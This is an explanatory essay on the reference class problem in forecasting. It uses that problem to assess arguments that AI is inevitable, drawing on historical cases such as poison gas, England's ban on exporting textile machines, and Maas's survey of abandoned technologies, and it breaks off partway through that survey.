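# How the choice of historical comparison shapes claims that AI is inevitable

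## What a reference class is, and what "inevitable" can mean

Arguments about whether people can stop or slow advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually rely on comparisons with earlier technologies. Some writers point to steam power, electricity and computing, which spread through the world economy, and conclude that AI will spread too, whatever anyone decides. Others point to nuclear weapons, lasers designed to blind soldiers, and germline editing (changes to human genes that children inherit). Governments or scientists held each of these back in some respect, and these writers conclude that they could hold back AI as well. Both groups predict a new case from old ones, but their sets of old cases barely overlap. Much of their disagreement therefore comes from their choice of cases, before they examine AI itself.

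A *reference class* is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to predict a new one. The *base rate* is the share of cases in that class that had a given outcome. A forecaster takes the *outside view* by predicting from how similar cases turned out and setting aside the details of the new case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended this approach in the 1970s to correct over-optimistic planning. People who estimate a project's cost from its plan tend to guess too low, and looking at the record of similar projects raises their estimate. The advice is good, but forecasters can follow it only if they already know which cases are similar.

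### One man, three risks of death

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a certain White American man will die before he turns 70. He is 60, he smokes, and he works in an office.

The insurer could start with his age and sex. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) follows an imaginary group of 100,000 newborn boys through life at the death rates of 2024. Of these, 85,721 reach 60 and 73,331 reach 70. The 12,390 deaths in between give a man of 60 a 14.5% chance of dying within ten years.

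Smoking changes the figure a good deal. *Updating the Know Your Chances Website to Include Smoking Status* (Woloshin, Landsman and colleagues, 2023) splits American death rates from 2016 to 2018 by smoking habit. For White men of 60, the ten-year risk of death was again 14.5% overall, but it was 9.7% for men who had never smoked, 13.2% for former smokers and 27.3% for current smokers. The paper treats the overall death rate as an average of the three groups' rates, weighted by group size. The 14.5% figure is too low for current smokers and too high for the other two groups, so it may not fit any individual man very well.

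Occupation, by contrast, lowers the estimate. *Mortality by occupation and industry among Japanese men* reports that in the 2015 fiscal year, the yearly age-adjusted death rate for male workers aged 25 to 64 was 101.0 per 100,000 overall and 53.7 for clerical workers, a little over half. If the same ratio held for American men of 60 (a large assumption, made only for illustration), the office worker's ten-year risk would be about 8%. Insee, the French national statistics institute, found a gap of similar size in France, where manual workers were more than twice as likely as managers to die between 35 and 65, at the death rates of 2020 to 2022.

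The insurer has 14.5%, 27.3% and roughly 8% for one man, and all three can be correct because each describes a group he belongs to. If someone has compiled a table for office workers who smoke, the insurer should use it. But the man also has a marital status, a home town and a family history that may or may not include heart disease. Each detail the insurer adds makes the group more like him but also smaller, until he is the only member left. The insurer can't calculate a death rate from that group, because he is still alive.

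### The reference class problem

The *reference class problem* is that one case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and nothing in the case itself determines which class to use.

The English logician John Venn described the reference class problem in a book on probability first published in 1866. He imagined a John Smith who is English, has consumption (tuberculosis), and is thinking of moving to Madeira. Suppose that living there harms nine out of ten English people and helps nine out of ten consumptives. Both statistics can be true, but they give opposite advice, and neither shows how English consumptives fare there. Nearly all of them might die in Madeira, if consumptives from other countries do well enough to keep the second figure at nine in ten. It is also possible that nearly all of them recover and that the English people harmed are mostly healthy ones.

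Venn distinguished this from the less serious problem of one class sitting inside another. In the 2024 life tables, people aged 60 have an 11.9% chance of dying before 70, and men of that age have a 14.5% chance. For a 60-year-old man, most people would readily use the figure for men, since it describes him more closely and is still based on many deaths. This approach doesn't work for John Smith, because neither the English nor the consumptives are a subgroup of the other. Venn conceded that in practice anyone forced to choose would go by the state of Smith's lungs and ignore his birthplace. That choice is sensible, but it relies on medical knowledge that neither statistic contains.

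The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the problem its present name in the twentieth century and proposed a rule for choosing a class. He accepted that the rule does not settle cases like the Madeira one. If two overlapping classes give different rates and there are no figures for the people who belong to both, he thought no conclusion follows until someone collects those figures.

AI looks much more like the Madeira case than the mild one. It resembles electricity in being useful almost everywhere, and nuclear weapons in that governments see it as a source of military power and danger. Few known past technologies combined these traits.

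Choosing a reference class is less of a problem for an insurer than for a forecaster of AI. An insurer covers thousands of people, so if two sets of tables disagree about many of them, it can wait and see what happens to those customers. At least one set of tables will turn out wrong, and the insurer can correct it. A forecaster of AI can't check predictions this way because AI arrives only once.

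Venn also noticed that publishing a rate can change how accurate it is. If the insurance office published both of its Madeira rates, English consumptives would start applying as consumptives to get the better terms. That would change the mix of people applying as English, and the English rate would no longer be accurate. Publishing a forecast about restraining AI can likewise affect whether it comes true, because the officials and engineers who would do the restraining can read it. If they come to believe that restraint is hopeless, they may never attempt it, and the forecast will then come true partly because they believed it.

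### Hájek's argument that no theory of probability escapes

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of every main interpretation of probability run into the problem of choosing a reference class. The problem is obvious in the frequency theory, which defines a probability as the share of cases in some class that had the outcome, so the number depends on the class. Hájek argued that switching to a different theory would not give the man of 60 a single risk of his own.

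The classical theory, which goes back to Laplace, defines probability as the fraction of equally possible cases that are favourable. The answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities, even when the event is the same. In a standard puzzle, a factory makes cubes with edges of up to one metre. What is the chance that the next cube has an edge of half a metre or less? It is 1/2 if all edge lengths are equally likely, 1/4 if all face areas are, and 1/8 if all volumes are. The second answer is 1/4 because a half-metre edge gives a face of a quarter of a square metre.

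In the logical theory, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a conclusion, and it changes with the evidence used and the language used to state it. The propensity theory treats probability as a physical tendency, like a loaded die's tendency to land on six. But a tendency is a property of a kind of set-up, and "a man of 60" and "a smoker of 60" are different kinds with different tendencies.

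The remaining theory is subjectivism, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. Its most permissive form requires only that the person's beliefs be consistent with one another, so the insurer could choose 8%, 14.5% or 27.3%. This avoids the reference class problem but gives the insurer no reason to pick one number over another. If the theory also requires people to match their beliefs to known frequencies, they have to decide which frequencies to use, and that is the reference class problem again.

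Hájek concludes that theories of probability that tell people something about what to expect face the reference class problem, while those that avoid it, which Hájek calls "no-theory" theories, leave it unclear why anyone should let probabilities guide their decisions. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine, against Jonathan Fuller's proposal that doctors should read probabilities as degrees of belief about the individual patient. Devanesan argues that the hard part is deciding which objective considerations should bear on the judgement, and that calling the result a belief does not make that decision easier.

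Hájek offers a partial solution. He holds that probability is fundamentally the chance of one thing *given* another. The man has one chance of dying before 70 given that he is a male smoker of 60, and another given that he is an office worker. On this view, there is no further fact about his "real" risk that these numbers could get right or wrong. Hájek thinks this dissolves what he calls the metaphysical side of the problem. The epistemological side remains, because the insurer still has to set one premium and must decide which condition to base it on.

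Ideally, it seems, the insurer should use everything it knows about the man. But there are seldom statistics for such a detailed description, so someone has to judge how far to trust the figures for broader groups. Similarly, "the probability that AI can be controlled" is incomplete until someone says what kind of technology they take AI to be, and people who disagree about the probability tend to disagree about the kind of technology.

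### Four outcomes and two durations

To calculate a base rate, we also need an outcome to count, and the word "inevitable" doesn't specify which one. An *inevitability claim* is the claim that a technology will be developed or adopted regardless of what people now choose. The claim could refer to any of four events, each of which can happen late or never.

- **The technology is invented.** Funders can put this off by refusing to pay for the research. A permanent stop would mean that nobody, anywhere, ever finds the idea again.
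- **It exists in usable form.** A moratorium or a shortage of some material can hold up the engineering for years. To stop it for good, people would have to keep the materials or the skills out of reach indefinitely.
- **It is in wide use.** Licensing rules and taxes slow adoption. A ban stops it only for as long as users obey.
- **People use it in the harmful way.** A treaty may hold until the next war, which is a delay. In a permanent stop the harmful use disappears, even if the technology itself stays common.

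Two more terms relate to the third outcome. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology among users, firms and countries after its invention. A *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity, is one that people use across most of the economy and that makes many further inventions possible. *Restraint* is a deliberate decision to delay, limit or forgo a feasible technology, or some use of it, and can apply to any of the four outcomes.

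Poison gas shows how far the answers can come apart for a single technology.

| Outcome | What happened | Did restraint hold? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Chemists had known chlorine and phosgene for a century or so by 1915. A chemist looking for insecticides found the nerve agent tabun in 1936. | No | No clear delay |
| Usable form | The German army released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and the British army followed in September. | No | 16 years at most, counting from an 1899 declaration against gas shells |
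| Wide adoption | Several states kept large stockpiles during the Cold War. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and its members finished destroying their declared stocks in 2023. | Not at first, later mostly yes | Since 1997, and states could still reverse it |
| Harmful use | Armies on both sides used gas in the First World War. The main European armies did not use it on each other's troops in the Second. Iraq used it in the 1980s and Syria in the 2010s. | In some wars | Years at a time, with relapses |

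One could fairly count poison gas as a technology that people managed to restrain, because of the 1997 convention, or as one they failed to restrain, because of its use at Ypres. The same is true of nuclear weapons. The base rate of successful restraint can therefore change a lot even if the cases in the reference class stay the same.

The time period also matters. Every man in the life tables eventually dies, so "death is inevitable" is true, but it doesn't help an insurer who needs the chance of death within ten years. An inevitability claim without a date is similarly unhelpful, because its defenders can call a ban that has held for fifty years a delay, and no finite record can prove them wrong. The claim that restraint "works" is almost as hard to disprove if a delay of any length counts as success. Only a claim that specifies both an outcome and a period can be checked against history.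 Whether a delay is worth having is a separate question that depends on what people would do with the time.

*Controllability* is how far people could delay, limit or steer a technology if they tried. Both camps want to know this about AI, but history is only indirect evidence because it shows what people did, not what they could have done. If nobody tried to stop a technology, its spread is weak evidence that they would have failed. A technology that disappeared because nobody wanted to buy it is no evidence that restraint works.

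One argument is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and computing, and since people have never kept such a technology from spreading for long, AI will be developed and adopted whatever they choose now. The opposing argument is that AI is a dangerous technology like nuclear weapons and germline editing, and since people have deliberately limited several such technologies, they could delay, limit or steer AI if they tried.

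## The view that AI will spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did

In *The future of AI is already written* (October 2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the three founders of the American start-up Mechanize, give an unusually bold version of the argument that AI will spread as electricity and computing did. They hold that people will invent much the same things in much the same order whatever they decide, including AI that replaces human workers altogether. They argue that a company able to build such AI can speed up its arrival or leave the job to someone else, but can't prevent it.

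Mechanize would profit if people believed this. The company wants to automate the whole economy, it sells simulated work tasks that AI developers use to train their models, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* describes a similar incentive among professional forecasters, who can get lecture fees and book contracts for their predictions. The founders' interest is a reason to look closely at the cases they chose, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

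### From the telephone to full automation

Inventions depend on earlier inventions. For example, nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues call this network of dependencies the "tech tree" and argue that people discover it rather than design it.

Their main evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same thing at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in a molten mineral and running a current through it. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical device the same day. British and German engineers ran the first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. The sociologist Robert Merton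 thought such coincidences were normal in science, and that discoveries made by only one person were the ones that needed a special explanation. The founders see the same pattern in AI. By their estimate, enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

Simultaneous invention does support part of their conclusion. If Bell had never lived, people would still have had telephones in the 1870s. Likewise, a single laboratory that gives up AI research will make little difference if several others are close behind. But Hall and Héroult drew on the same science, lived in industrial economies and hoped to sell to similar customers, and nobody was trying to stop either of them. Their case shows that one inventor matters little when others are working towards the same goal, but it doesn't show what happens when governments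 oppose a technology.

The founders' other evidence comes from civilisations that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, its people had developed separately from Europeans for more than 10,000 years. Yet both the Aztecs and the Spanish had irrigation, cities laid out on grids, currency, tax officials, a hereditary nobility and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution and that societies with the same problem will converge on it. They compare this to the evolution of eyes. Vertebrates and octopuses and their relatives evolved eyes independently, but both groups' eyes have a lens, an iris and a retina.

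None of this shows that attempts to stop a technology would fail, so the founders turn to some that did. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers without halting the growth of Protestantism. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within about five years. The founders set nuclear power aside because it has good substitutes, count nuclear weapons as a failure of restraint, and think human cloning has been feasible for too short a time for us to learn much from it. Their general rule is that restraint fails when a technology offers its adopters quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

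The founders argue that AI would offer such advantages because a machine could in principle perform any task, and that a country that refused AI would soon fall far behind the others. Competition would also favour AI that replaces workers over AI that helps them. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. The founders compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can delay the water with barriers, but it will reach the valley floor at a time the founders don't specify.

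### Bostrom's conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already proposed a more careful version of this idea, the *technological completion conjecture*, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He conjectures that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

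Because of the "if" clause, the conjecture could still be true if a collapse of civilisation or a general end to research prevented advanced AI. While research continues, funders can change which capabilities come first. But as instruments and general knowledge improve, the neglected capabilities become easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough.

Bostrom stresses that the conjecture isn't true by definition. It would be false if some possible technology stayed too difficult however long people worked on it, or if people could develop an important technology but never did. If humanity permanently gave up advanced AI but carried on with other research, that might well be an example of the second. The conjecture therefore can't prove that an attempt to give up advanced AI would fail, because anyone who accepts the conjecture has already assumed that it would.

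The conjecture also has no deadline. Anders Sandberg, a former colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, illustrates it with Leonardo da Vinci, who imagined a flying machine with a rotating screw centuries before anyone built a helicopter, and with Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculators in the nineteenth century. Engineers completed most of one in 1991, and Sandberg adds in *Differential Technology Development* that the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have made it. These examples fit the conjecture, but someone could accept them all and still hope to delay AI by fifty years.

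The conjecture also predicts only two of the four outcomes that people may mean by "inevitable": invention and a usable form. It leaves wide adoption and harmful use open. Bostrom notes that people who obtain a capability may use it in various ways or not at all.

### Suleyman's law of spread

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, argues that almost every foundational technology, from the plough to the telephone, becomes cheaper and easier to use and then spreads widely. He attributes this to competition among inventors, firms and leaders. In Porchlight Books' extract from *The Coming Wave* (2024), he calls the pattern a "seemingly immutable law". According to an Air University review of the book, he counts 24 general-purpose technologies that spread across the globe before the present one.

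Suleyman also argues that inventors lose control of what they make. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified that most buyers wanted music. Suleyman calls this a problem of containment, which *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025) defines as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage. He writes that containing AI and synthetic biology does not look possible today. He still wants people to try, unlike Mechanize's founders, who welcome the uncontained spread that he fears. He proposes ten steps towards containment and thinks that early decisions by engineers and societies can still affect the outcome.

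When inventors lose control of a technology, that is weak evidence that governments cannot control it either. One of Suleyman's own examples is the refrigerator makers who used chlorofluorocarbons without expecting them to damage the ozone layer. The makers had no control over that damage, but governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals and later phased out nearly all production.

Suleyman's example of a failed ban, the Ottoman Empire's attempt to restrict printing, is also questionable. Other writers cite the same restriction as a ban that held until 1727. Sandberg finds little evidence for a comprehensive ban and suspects that Europeans exaggerated the restriction to explain why the empire seemed backward. According to a review in Issues in Science and Technology, professional historians would also find the image of technological waves simplistic.

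A more basic problem with the count of 24 is that a technology has to spread before it counts as general-purpose, so one that people held back could not be on the list. Even if restraint usually worked, every technology on such a list would have spread. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because some kinds of case are more likely than others to be recorded or counted. A fairer list would cover every technology that once looked useful for almost everything, including those that disappointed their backers and any that governments stopped, but it would be much harder to compile.

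### England's ban on exporting machines

Two of Mechanize's founders had earlier looked for cases in which a government tried to hold back a technology as economically important as AI. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster than today's rich economies, and whether regulation could prevent this. They call the historical record "sparse" because few technologies, if any, could have raised output tenfold. The closest examples they find are Neolithic farming methods and the machines of the Industrial Revolution, and they describe an attempt at control only for the machines.

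In 1719 Parliament outlawed the recruitment of skilled British workers for jobs abroad. Between 1750 and 1785 it banned the export of textile tools and machines, and then of many ironworking tools. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, still sailed to America in 1789 and had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Parliament dropped the restrictions on emigrating workers in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. Erdil and Besiroglu, drawing on work by the historian David Jeremy, report that people smuggled out machines, blueprints and skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s. They conclude that England failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its industrial technology.

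This is good evidence that one country can't keep a very profitable technology to itself for long. It is weaker evidence about whether countries could agree to limit a technology they all feared, because Parliament was protecting a monopoly. British manufacturers were free to use the machines at home, and foreign manufacturers badly wanted them. The laws may also have slowed the machines' spread. Richard Arkwright patented his spinning frame in 1769, 21 years before Slater's was running, and nobody knows how long Americans would have waited if exports had been legal.

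A single case also gives a very uncertain base rate. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple method for small samples, estimates the chance of success after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With one real failure of restraint and no successes, the rule gives the next attempt a 1 in 3 chance of succeeding. If each of Suleyman's 24 technologies counted as a failure of restraint, the chance would be 1 in 26, or about 4%. The longer list supports a more confident forecast that restraint will fail, but only because it includes technologies that nobody seriously tried to stop.

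In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu thought regulation could block explosive growth but probably wouldn't, and they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They also expected that governments could limit the largest training runs for some time, because a run of more than about 10²⁷ calculations needs so much hardware, though better software and cheaper chips would gradually make enforcement harder. The 2025 essay uses the same episode from British history, but by then Erdil and Besiroglu were calling full automation inevitable.

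### Which replies succeed

Luke Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, answers the Mechanize essay point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He begins with the wheel, which Mechanize's founders list among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. The Maya built raised limestone roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but had no vehicles. Some historians attribute this to a lack of draught animals. Drago replies that people can push carts and wheelbarrows themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only as pack animals.

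The wheel refutes the claim that societies adopt the same technologies in the same order, since in this case invention didn't lead to wide use. It is less helpful to anyone who hopes to restrain AI, because there is no sign that an Aztec ruler considered carts and rejected them. People may have had little use for them.

Drago gives other cases of long delay. Greek craftsmen made a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. The recipe for Roman concrete stayed lost for nearly two thousand years. Mechanize's founders could answer that all these technologies were eventually developed or recovered. Drago objects that a prediction with no time limit is unfalsifiable, which is true of any undated claim of inevitability. Even if AI is certain to arrive eventually, it could still be delayed by decades.

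He also notices that the founders narrow their claim. They first write that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, and later that only those with overwhelming advantages are unstoppable. If the founders judged the size of an advantage by whether restraint had failed, no case could disprove their rule. They could fix this by estimating the advantage beforehand, which is at least possible for AI, but they would then have to apply the same test to every past technology cited on either side of the argument.

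Drago's claim that people who truly believed in inevitability wouldn't bother to recruit is weaker, because someone who thinks a gold rush is inevitable still has a good reason to get there first.

His best evidence that people can steer technology is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for wind and solar power long before it could compete with coal on cost, as it now does. MIT Technology Review gives a smaller example: household refrigerators run on electric motors rather than gas because, decades ago, the electricity industry influenced what consumers bought. In both cases people changed how they produced electricity or refrigeration but did not give it up, so the examples better support the claim that people can choose among kinds of AI than the claim that they can go without it.

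Drago applies the same reasoning to the history of AI. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return. He thinks such choices brought general-purpose AI decades closer. That is hard to establish, since nobody can observe what would have happened if Google had kept the transformer secret, but a difference of a few years is easy to believe.

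Other critics of Mechanize point to movable type, which changed Europe far more than China even though Chinese printers had it about four centuries before Gutenberg. Chinese printers needed thousands of characters, while European printers needed a few dozen letters. So the effects of an invention depend heavily on where people use it. But this doesn't show that people control those effects, because nobody designed the Chinese script to slow down printing.

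The same critics argue that history depends on rare moments when one person's decision matters enormously. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm, and he may have prevented a nuclear war. If such moments are common enough, small differences should accumulate until possible histories diverge. *Human agency at stake*, which accepts that automation is inevitable, objects that this view explains history by the will of powerful individuals and neglects impersonal forces. The objection looks right about invention. If Bell's lawyer had missed his appointment, Gray might have got the patent, but people would have had much the same telephone. The critics have the better case about how technologies are used, because nothing about the design of missiles determined what Petrov would do.

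*Water Above the Ocean* concedes more to Mechanize than the other replies do, but this barely weakens its argument. Its author, a self-described technological determinist, thinks Britain was always going to lose its empire, but the way it did so still mattered to the people who lived there. Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully, while when India became independent in 1947, millions of people had to leave their homes and hundreds of thousands died. Sandberg makes a related point about the order of inventions. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come earlier, they could have prevented the great epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

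### The same technologies as evidence for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also compare AI to electricity, computers and the internet, but draw a different conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades and argue that people can remain in control of it. They reject technological determinism.

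The argument for this view depends on distinguishing the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Methods can improve very quickly while adoption stays slow, because people have to change how they work. The main example is electric power. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, electricity did little for measured productivity. Factories had run their machines by belts from one central steam engine, and many owners at first just replaced it with a large electric motor. The big gains came after they rearranged whole factories around the flow of production, which also required new ways of organising, hiring and training workers.

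Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In use, it missed two thirds of cases. Failures like this are a reason for hospitals to adopt AI slowly and for regulators to require them to. As examples of regulation, Narayanan and Kapoor cite US rules on medical devices and the trading curbs that followed a sudden stock market crash in 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

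The economist Amar Bhidé draws a similar lesson from earlier multi-purpose technologies, which he says developed gradually as many different users worked out what to do with them.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate this view for a period of faster progress. They call AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They still think the speed of adoption will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years. They want institutions to reform such bottlenecks where this is safe, and they criticise people who treat existing arrangements as fixed. They therefore accept much of Mechanize's account of invention but dispute its account of adoption.

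The disagreement is largely about whether organisations must reorganise around AI, as factories did around electric motors. Mechanize's cleaning robot takes over an existing job without any change to the building's layout. If most AI workers were like that, forty years would be a poor guide to how long AI will take to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor reported that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now more than two years old. Kapoor and colleagues have since described rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check, and a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended work such as original research. Under that pattern, some jobs could change quickly and others later.

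Nobody chose the forty-year delay in electrification, so it isn't evidence that people can delay a technology on purpose. But the delay did give institutions time to act. American states began setting up commissions to regulate electricity companies in 1907, well before most factories had finished converting to electric power.

Britain's textile machines fit this reading as well as the other one. Parliament could not stop the machines from leaving the country, but it could affect how mill owners used them. In 1833, about sixty years after Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill, it banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited the hours of older children, and appointed inspectors to enforce the rules.

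## The view that AI can be held back because other technologies were

Parliament's factory laws governed machines that had already spread, but other writers think people can decide not to build a dangerous technology in the first place. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made this case in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He feared that robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines would one day copy themselves, so that a single release, unlike a single bomb, could get out of control. He thought shields against them would have side effects that were at least as dangerous. The only realistic option he saw was *relinquishment*, meaning giving up the most dangerous technologies and some of the knowledge behind them.

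Joy's main precedent was biological weapons, which the US government gave up unilaterally in 1969. By his account, officials realised that the weapons took enormous effort to create but would then be easy for hostile states and terrorists to copy, so the country would be safer without them. Treaties later banned biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993). The US decision is good evidence that a powerful state can stop by itself when it thinks stopping is in its own interest, but poor evidence that rivals will follow, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme.

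Joy admitted that his case was harder than the nuclear one. In 1945 governments could separate military from commercial nuclear work reasonably well and detect radioactivity from a distance. Companies would develop the new technologies for profit, so inspectors would have to look into private businesses on a scale nobody had tried.

Joy also expected the new technologies to need only knowledge, without large facilities or rare materials. So far this has been wrong for *frontier AI*, the most capable systems at a given time, because training them takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Some current proposals depend on this need for chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments limit the computing power developers can use for training, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. It also proposes restricting research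 that makes AI more capable, much as Joy wanted to restrict knowledge.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, replied the same year in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He argued that the developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and oversight were the better response.

### Grace's case that slowing technology is ordinary

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, noticed that people who feared extinction from AI seldom considered slowing it down. She thought one reason was that they assumed slowing any technology would be radical and unheard of. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she replied that people pursue hardly any of the technologies they could. She listed about ten areas, including fracking, recreational drugs and genetically modified food, in which she guessed that worries about safety or ethics had drastically slowed valuable work.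 For example, American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

Grace also gives an example of a technology that was delayed although nobody objected to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Around 1930, bacterial illnesses were killing some 300,000 Americans a year. Grace infers that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. That seems broadly right, though the delay also had a technical cause, since Fleming could not purify the unstable substance. The example is also weak evidence about whether a government could have stopped a drug company that badly wanted to make penicillin.

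Grace's other argument is about races, where people often assume that if one country slows down, another will win. She models this as a game in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. She then adds a chance that building by either player destroys everything, in which case each loses ten units. The table gives the average result for one player.

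| Chance that building destroys everything | Build alone | Both hold back | Both build | Hold back while the other builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (arms race) | +9 | 0 | −1 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 |
| 100% ("suicide race") | −11 | 0 | −11 | −10 |

Whatever the other player does, building is the better choice in the arms race and holding back is the better choice in the suicide race. At 50%, each player does best by matching the other, so two players who trust each other can both hold back.

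If *p* is the chance of destruction in this game, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which falls below zero when *p* passes 45%. If the other player builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10, so holding back becomes better when *p* passes 90%. Grace made up the payoffs, and the real thresholds could be far from these. For AI, the loss in a disaster would be much larger than ten times the cost of building, which would lower the first threshold. The second would stay at 90%, because once the other player builds, the risk of disaster is the same whether or not the first player does too.

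*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to find conditions under which it would be in a country's own interest to introduce a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant work). The results of such models depend heavily on how dangerous governments believe AI to be.

That belief also affects which past technologies make a good comparison. If building superintelligence would almost certainly kill its builders, it resembles the many useless machines that nobody makes, and there is no need for a precedent of people giving up something that benefits them. If the danger is small, or falls mostly on other people, the relevant precedents are profitable technologies that people gave up anyway.

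### What counts as a resisted temptation

In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts has looked for precedents in which an actor, such as a firm or a government, did not pursue a technology even though it might have expected to capture substantial value from it. A case qualifies only if the actor held back out of concern about downsides that would not directly affect it, such as ethical objections or risks to people with no recourse.

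Joy's example of biological weapons fails the last condition, at least as he describes the decision, because the United States was protecting itself. A company that drops a product for fear of losing money fails it too. The test is useful because it matches the situation that worries people most about AI, in which a developer collects the profits and everyone else shares the risk. But it excludes cases of enlightened self-interest, which would be the better comparison if AI threatens its developers as much as anyone else.

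Few cases have been investigated thoroughly. In October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three cases that the group had studied (nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers) and eleven that it considered plausible but had not studied. The unstudied cases include airships, dietary restrictions and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. Airships seem a doubtful example, since aeroplanes were faster.

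The value at stake in the three cases studied ranged from hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars. However, AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives one main reason for doubt, which is that nobody knows who could have captured that value. If society would gain a trillion dollars from a technology but no single company could earn more than ten billion, a company that held back gave up at most ten billion. AI developers probably expect to keep a larger share of the value.

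### Maas's survey of paths untaken

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher then at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compiled a much broader collection of cases in which technologies were delayed, restrained or abandoned for any reason. He counted about 160 candidates, said that many needed much more analysis, and described his ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well it would transfer to AI as subjective.

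He presented a selection in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog. The examples have very different causes.

| Cause | Technology | Maas's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Mechanised sawmills in England | Investors avoided them for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them |
| Cost | Nuclear-powered aircraft | Their backers gave up because of the expense and the risks |
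| Politics | French hovertrains | Members of the state elite had conflicts of interest |
| Moral concern and fear of harm | Exotic American nuclear weapons, such as a cruise missile with a nuclear engine | Officials worried about the risks and about treaty commitments |
| Chance | The flying shuttle, a simple aid to weaving | People had woven cloth for five thousand years before anyone introduced it in 1733 |
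| Chance | Neural networks, the basis of today's AI | Early funding and hardware favoured a rival approach, which may have cost decades |

The two cases of chance are not restraint, because nobody chose to hold the technology back. They do count against the claim by Mechanize's founders that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right. The sawmills are an odd case, since a law that did not exist held them back. The cases under politics and moral concern matter most for whether people can stop a technology on purpose, but their details are often less clear than a one-line entry suggests. Three of Maas's examples have enough history behind them to judge.

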